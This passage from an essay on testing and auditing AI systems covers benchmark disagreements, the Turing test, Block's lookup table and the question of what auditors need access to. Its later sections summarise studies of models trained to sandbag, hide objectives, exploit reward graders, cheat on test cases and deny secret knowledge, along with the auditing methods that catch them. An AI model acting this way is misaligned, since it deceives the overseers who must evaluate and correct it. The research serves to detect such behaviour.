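- It may be due to chance. The October round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models typically varied by 40 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 12 points, and a gap of 17 could easily be luck. If it varied by 20 points, the standard error would be 6 and luck would be unlikely.
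- The marking may have been biased, if the markers knew which model had done the work and preferred one of them.
- The models may have different strengths. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. If the new versions differ in a similar way, Epoch's tasks may call more on what Fable does well.
- Astra may misunderstand open-ended requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this view in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Hong and colleagues found that models generally did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones.
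- Astra may be good at producing what automated graders reward. Mowshowitz suspects this as well. It would raise a model's score on benchmarks with such graders but not its score from people.

One experiment could separate these explanations, because each predicts something different about the gap. Epoch would first have outsiders re-mark the original work without knowing which model produced it. It would then give both models a large set of new tasks, each in two versions, one phrased casually, as a manager might, and one with every requirement spelled out. People would mark all the results blind, and an automated grader would mark them separately.

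| Explanation | Original work, marked blind | New tasks, casual request | New tasks, full instructions | New tasks, casual request, automated grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Stays | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Biased marking | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Different strengths | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Misunderstood requests | Stays | Stays | Shrinks | Stays |
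| Pleasing automated graders | Stays | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |

If the gap stayed throughout, Epoch could check whether separate index scores for mathematics and software engineering predict which model does better on each task. Both models should also have comparable computing budgets. Mowshowitz notes that on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 leads at its highest effort setting but only ties with its rivals at the next one down.

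Another benchmark of professional work ranks the two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) gave models 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The lead is about six tasks, so chance could explain it. Most of it may also come from one field, alignment, where Mowshowitz quotes the benchmark's makers as reporting 37.6% for Astra and 9.3% for Fable 5.2. If the 11 fields count equally, alignment alone adds 2.6 points of the 2.9-point lead.

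Much of Astra's gain in alignment score came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who considers Astra "pretty misaligned", doubts that such scores measure alignment. The score and his judgement could both be accurate, because asking permission in an insurance task is only one part of what people mean by alignment.

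Kan and colleagues also published a second ranking, without the three fields in which safety filters sometimes block a model from attempting a task. They think either ranking could be called correct, and the inferential account explains why. A laboratory choosing a model for biology research needs the ranking that counts blocked tasks as failures, since a blocked model is no use to it, while a researcher who wants to know what the models can do needs the ranking that leaves those fields out.

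### Is anything there besides the tests?

Few people now defend Bridgman's slogan, but a more careful operationalist can argue that the only useful facts are which scores predict which others, and that assuming an underlying ability adds nothing. The best argument for this comes from the English psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1916 that tests can correlate as if they measured one general ability even when no such ability exists.

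Suppose performance depends on 1,000 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test draws on 500 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 250 skills, so their scores correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. A statistician who analysed dozens of such tests would find a single factor behind them all and might call it reasoning. The statistician could not tell from the correlations alone that the factor reflected only the overlap in the skills the tests draw on.

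The realist's best argument is that a test can be wrong. Suppose two models both score 94% on a mathematics test, one because it can solve the problems and the other because it memorised the answers. Nearly everyone would say that the test was wrong about the second model. An operationalist can say only that the second model's score fails to predict its results on other tests. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the first model's score does predict its results, even on new problems with a different format and different markers. The obvious explanation is that something about the first model produces all of those results.

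The realist is right that scores can reflect something beyond a single test. Otherwise, Kearns could not have predicted results on tests left out of the fitting. But given Thomson's argument, we still cannot conclude that this is one ability that deserves the name "reasoning".

Unlike Thomson, AI researchers can intervene on the abilities. They could train one copy of a model further on number series and another on logic puzzles, then give both a range of other tests. If a single ability underlies the scores, scores on the other tests should improve in the same proportions whichever training the copy received. If the tests share many separate skills, the pattern of improvement should depend on which skills the training exercised.

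## When to look inside

Training one copy of a model on number series and another on logic puzzles requires the model's weights, which most outside testers do not have. Whether testers need the weights depends on what they want to claim. A hospital can show from the rotas alone that its system gives younger nurses more free weekends. But some philosophers hold that words such as "intelligent" and "understands" also describe how a system produces its behaviour, and two systems can produce the same rotas in different ways.

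### Turing's test

In 1950, the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with one that people could answer by experiment. In what became known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. They see only text, so they cannot judge the machine by how it is built.

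*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the first controlled version of this three-way test that a machine passed. The judges, American students and paid online participants, played 1,023 games of up to five minutes each.

| Machine | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to act as a shy young person who uses slang | 73% |
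| Meta's Llama 3.1, told the same | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, told only to pass as human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, told only to pass as human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told only to pass as human | 21% |

A score near 50% could mean that the judges were guessing. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and the judges usually recognised it as a machine. The results also depended heavily on the instructions, so the pass applies to GPT-4.5 with a particular persona rather than to the model in general.

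Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected that ChatGPT 5.2 would not pass as human in Finnish, which is much rarer than English in training data. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), they averaged 0.03, with a 95% margin of about 0.33 either way, so the sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine. Judges who treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author were wrong more often than right. The experiment had no simple chatbot like ELIZA for comparison. Segersven and Henttonen think the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, which depends on the judges as well as the machine.

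### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass the Turing test without any intelligence. Suppose programmers fill an enormous table with sensible replies to everything a judge might type in an hour, taking into account what the judge has already typed. The machine only looks up its replies in the table. Its answers would be as good as the programmers', but the intelligence behind them would belong to the programmers. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

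To estimate the size of the table roughly, suppose the judge types 40 words in five minutes and, at each point, only ten words could sensibly come next. The table would then need an entry for each of the 10^40 sequences the judge could type. If each entry took up a single carbon atom, the table would weigh about 200 billion tonnes. A ten-minute conversation at the same pace would need 10^80 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an hour-long one would need 10^480.

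So nobody could feasibly build Block's machine. A language model with a trillion weights of two bytes each has room for about 40 billion replies of 50 characters, a negligible fraction of 10^40. The full table could be compressed into that space only if the compressed version computed most of its replies as needed, and then it would no longer be a lookup table.

This helps a tester with a real machine, though it does not refute Block, who was arguing about what intelligence is and needed only a machine that is possible in principle. Good replies to a wide range of unpredictable questions, together with a limit on the machine's size, are evidence that it computes its replies from something far more compact than a list. The limit is essential because, by Moore's second theorem, some other machine always fits the record without one.

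The evidence is weaker if the questions are predictable. In 61% of Jones and Bergen's games, judges made small talk, and a short list of stock replies could handle much of it. Judges were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the machine's instructions. The argument also doesn't establish what kind of computation produces the replies, or whether it counts as thinking.

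### The argument over access

People who audit AI systems need to decide what access to ask for. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

- With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and see the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible words.
- White-box access covers the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. It also includes gradients, which show how a slight change to any of these numbers would affect the output, and permission to train the model further.
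- Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the code, the documentation and the company's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that a system has too many possible inputs for auditors to understand it from queries alone. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. They also cannot test the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who can train the model further might uncover a dormant ability, and one with access to the training data can check whether it contained the test questions.

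Some researchers compare a black-box audit to evaluating software without reading or changing its source code. This comparison overstates how useful internal access currently is for large networks, because programmers write source code for people to read, while training produces weights that people can't easily interpret.

Google took the opposite position in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in making it. There are still good reasons to value behavioural evidence. A behavioural test applies to any design, so judges in a Turing test could question a person, ELIZA and GPT-4.5 in the same way. Outsiders can repeat it without the model's weights. It also measures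 what the system does to people, who suffer the same harm from a bad decision whatever produced it.

Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, points out that a company that rents a model usually cannot inspect it, but can observe what its own application does to users. The risk from a fault also depends on where the model is used. A model that invents drug doses is more dangerous on a hospital ward than in a spelling game. These are good reasons to audit the application, though such an audit gives little protection against harms that have not yet appeared.

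Casper and colleagues want internal access in addition to queries, so the practical disagreement is about how much it adds.

### Hiding something for auditors to find

Researchers have investigated this by training a model to hide something and asking auditors with different kinds of access to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a language model that had been trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found this hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. One tool that helped was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. However, a single team's failure is weak evidence, and because that team lacked both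 the weights and the data, the result does not show which of them it needed.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute made the auditors' task harder by including innocent models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to identify those two, using queries and activations. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three innocent models, and reported that it was confident only one model should be deployed, which was a sandbagger.

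The auditors then had another 80 hours, when they could also train the models, and judged two of the five correctly. Their best technique was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models in every case the researchers tested, during or after the game. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. One team and five models are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the experiment suggests that changing a model can be more useful than reading its activations, and more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

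Queries worked better than reading activations in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model answered questions as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective technique was to write the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let it continue. This revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of model. Tools that read activations also helped, but less, because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations.

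Cywiński and colleagues class prefilling, in which the user writes the start of the model's reply, as black-box because it involves only text. But many commercial chatbots do not allow it, so an auditor may have to negotiate even for black-box access.

### Which tools helped

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

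| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unformatted text for the model to continue, in many versions written by a second model | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would say, prompted in the same way | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, prompted in the same way | 51.6% |
| Any one of these techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
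| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The benefit came mainly from trying a wide variety of prompts. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but having the model continue unformatted text achieved 86.6%. On the hardest models, no tool, whether or not it used activations, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

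These scores measure the auditor's skill as well as the information it received. One model cheated at programming by writing answers that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same evidence.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separate the two in theory by considering the best possible auditor. Let D be the record of queries and replies, V the model's own explanation, W an internal reading, X a new input and Y the model's output for it. If A is the highest accuracy with which anyone could predict Y from the information in brackets and X, then

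0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2)

where I is the information that the internal reading gives about the output, beyond what D, V and X already give. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the reading adds 0.005 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points. If the record already determines the output for every input, I is zero and no internal reading can improve the predictions.

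To test how much real internal tools help, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by rules that used between one and four of ten listed facts. The auditor saw ten random decisions and had to predict others. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking for the explanation worked best, with 81.8% accuracy. When they had learned no explanation, the auditor reached 75.0% accuracy from the ten decisions alone and 79.7% with the best internal tool. The tool's advantage was about ten percentage points when the auditor saw only three decisions, and it shrank as the auditor saw more.

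Only tools based on gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to a small change in each fact, consistently helped. An auditor could learn something similar by changing one fact at a time, but the experiment did not let auditors choose the cases, so internal access partly replaced further queries.

### Planted behaviour and natural behaviour

In all these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour, and how they did so affects what tools can detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give models the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, at roughly equal strength. Tools that read activations worked much better after some methods than others. Models that learned a quirk as part of more ordinary training were often harder to read, so experiments with planted behaviour may make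 the tools look too good.

Careless training of the test models can also make these tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some of the models from *Pando* had partly lost their general ability to hold a conversation. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. One tool, which translates activations into likely words, improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. There is therefore no simple way to adjust the earlier scores to estimate how well the tools work on ordinary models.

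Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to ordinary requests, rather than planting it, and tested possible causes by editing the requests. In one case, Google's Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. The code called two numbers "max" and "min", although "max" was not the highest value the code could produce. When the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies.

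An AI auditor then had to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools that read activations helped it predict better than reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the request and the behaviour, but very rarely indicated that the feature caused the behaviour. Testing the causes of a behaviour directly cost only one or two dollars. However, the study covered only behaviour whose causes such edits can reveal. It is weaker evidence about questions with no clear behavioural test, such as whether a model that never mentioned being tested had recognised the test.

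### Is looking inside a different method?

Ashby suggested that all real objects are black boxes. Anyone can see how a bicycle's pedals drive the wheel, but the forces that hold the metal together are invisible, and a child learns to ride without knowing about them. Opening a box reveals smaller boxes, which the investigator has to study through their own inputs and outputs.

Much research on the insides of neural networks treats part of a network as a smaller black box. Suppose a rota system uses a language model, and a tester gives it two versions of a nurse's file that differ only in the nurse's age, 28 or 58. The tester records the activations in one layer while the model processes the younger nurse's file, copies them into the same layer while it processes the older nurse's, and sees whether the older nurse now gets the younger one's shifts. Researchers call this activation patching.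 It is an intervention like those on the maze agents, except that the tester changes activations inside the network instead of moving a reward. Here the smaller black box is the layer, which takes in numbers from the layer before it and passes numbers on to the next.

Karvonen and colleagues treated interventions on activations in much the same way. They did not let their auditor change activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose result the auditor had to predict.

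Looking inside a system therefore involves the same difficulties as testing its behaviour, on a smaller scale. A probe trained to detect deception may be detecting something else. In the sandbagging game, such probes correctly raised suspicion of one model but also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. A tester who patches a whole layer may change much more than the model's information about age. A component that behaves one way in 1,000 runs may behave differently in the next.

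*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, February 2026) accepts that investigators may never get beyond observing a system's behaviour. It draws on constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory needs to fit everything people can observe, but need not be true of what they cannot. Müller, Toborek and colleagues propose that users of an AI system maintain a simpler, readable model of it, such as a set of rules. The rules must match the system's output in every recorded case, and the users must revise them whenever a new case conflicts. The rules are not meant to describe the system's true reasoning. If a system judges whether shellfish are old enough to harvest, for example, fish farmers and inspectors could consult the same rules.

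The record must contain the inputs and outputs, and may also include other measurements taken from the system. On this view, an activation is one more observation for the rules to fit, and is not special evidence of what the system is "really" doing. This agrees with Ashby and helps to prevent exaggerated claims about a model's thoughts. But fitting the record is a low standard for predicting new cases, because a list of the recorded cases would meet it perfectly. Müller and colleagues offer no guarantee for new cases. When several rules fit equally well, they choose the most useful one, judging usefulness partly by how easily people can understand the rule.

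Ashby's comparison fails in one respect, because a network's weights and code describe it completely, and nobody has such a description of a bicycle. An engineer who had the table of Moore's many-storeyed machine could find the fault at the top without running the machine. Reasoning of this kind covers every input, not just those tried in experiments. Nobody can usually reason this way about a large language model, so researchers rely on experiments. This is a practical limit that better methods could change.

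### What internal access adds

Internal access gives a tester extra readings, which can show which attempts came closest to a failure. Casper and colleagues argue that gradients therefore make searches for failures more efficient.

Looking inside also lets auditors intervene in more ways. They can train a model on one correct answer if they suspect it of deliberately underperforming, or test a model without its filter. They can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, which is hard to do by rewording the test without changing it in other ways. These interventions can have side effects, so auditors need a control, such as an equally large change to unrelated activations.

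Knowing how a system works reduces the number of explanations a tester has to consider. A tester who can only send queries cannot rule out a hidden counter that will change a chatbot's behaviour after its millionth conversation. With access to the whole system, the tester may be able to show that its weights stay fixed and that nothing, including the date, passes from one conversation to the next, which leaves the system nowhere to store a count. Similarly, a complete record of the training data can rule out the explanation that a model memorised the answers to a test. In both cases, the tester also has to check that the system the company provides for inspection is the one its customers use.

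The hospital should start by swapping names and dates of birth on invented rotas, because this takes little effort and will usually show what the system responds to. If the hospital suspects that someone has planted a rare phrase that makes the system favour certain staff, it should ask the supplier for the training data and the weights, because more invented rotas are unlikely to contain the phrase.
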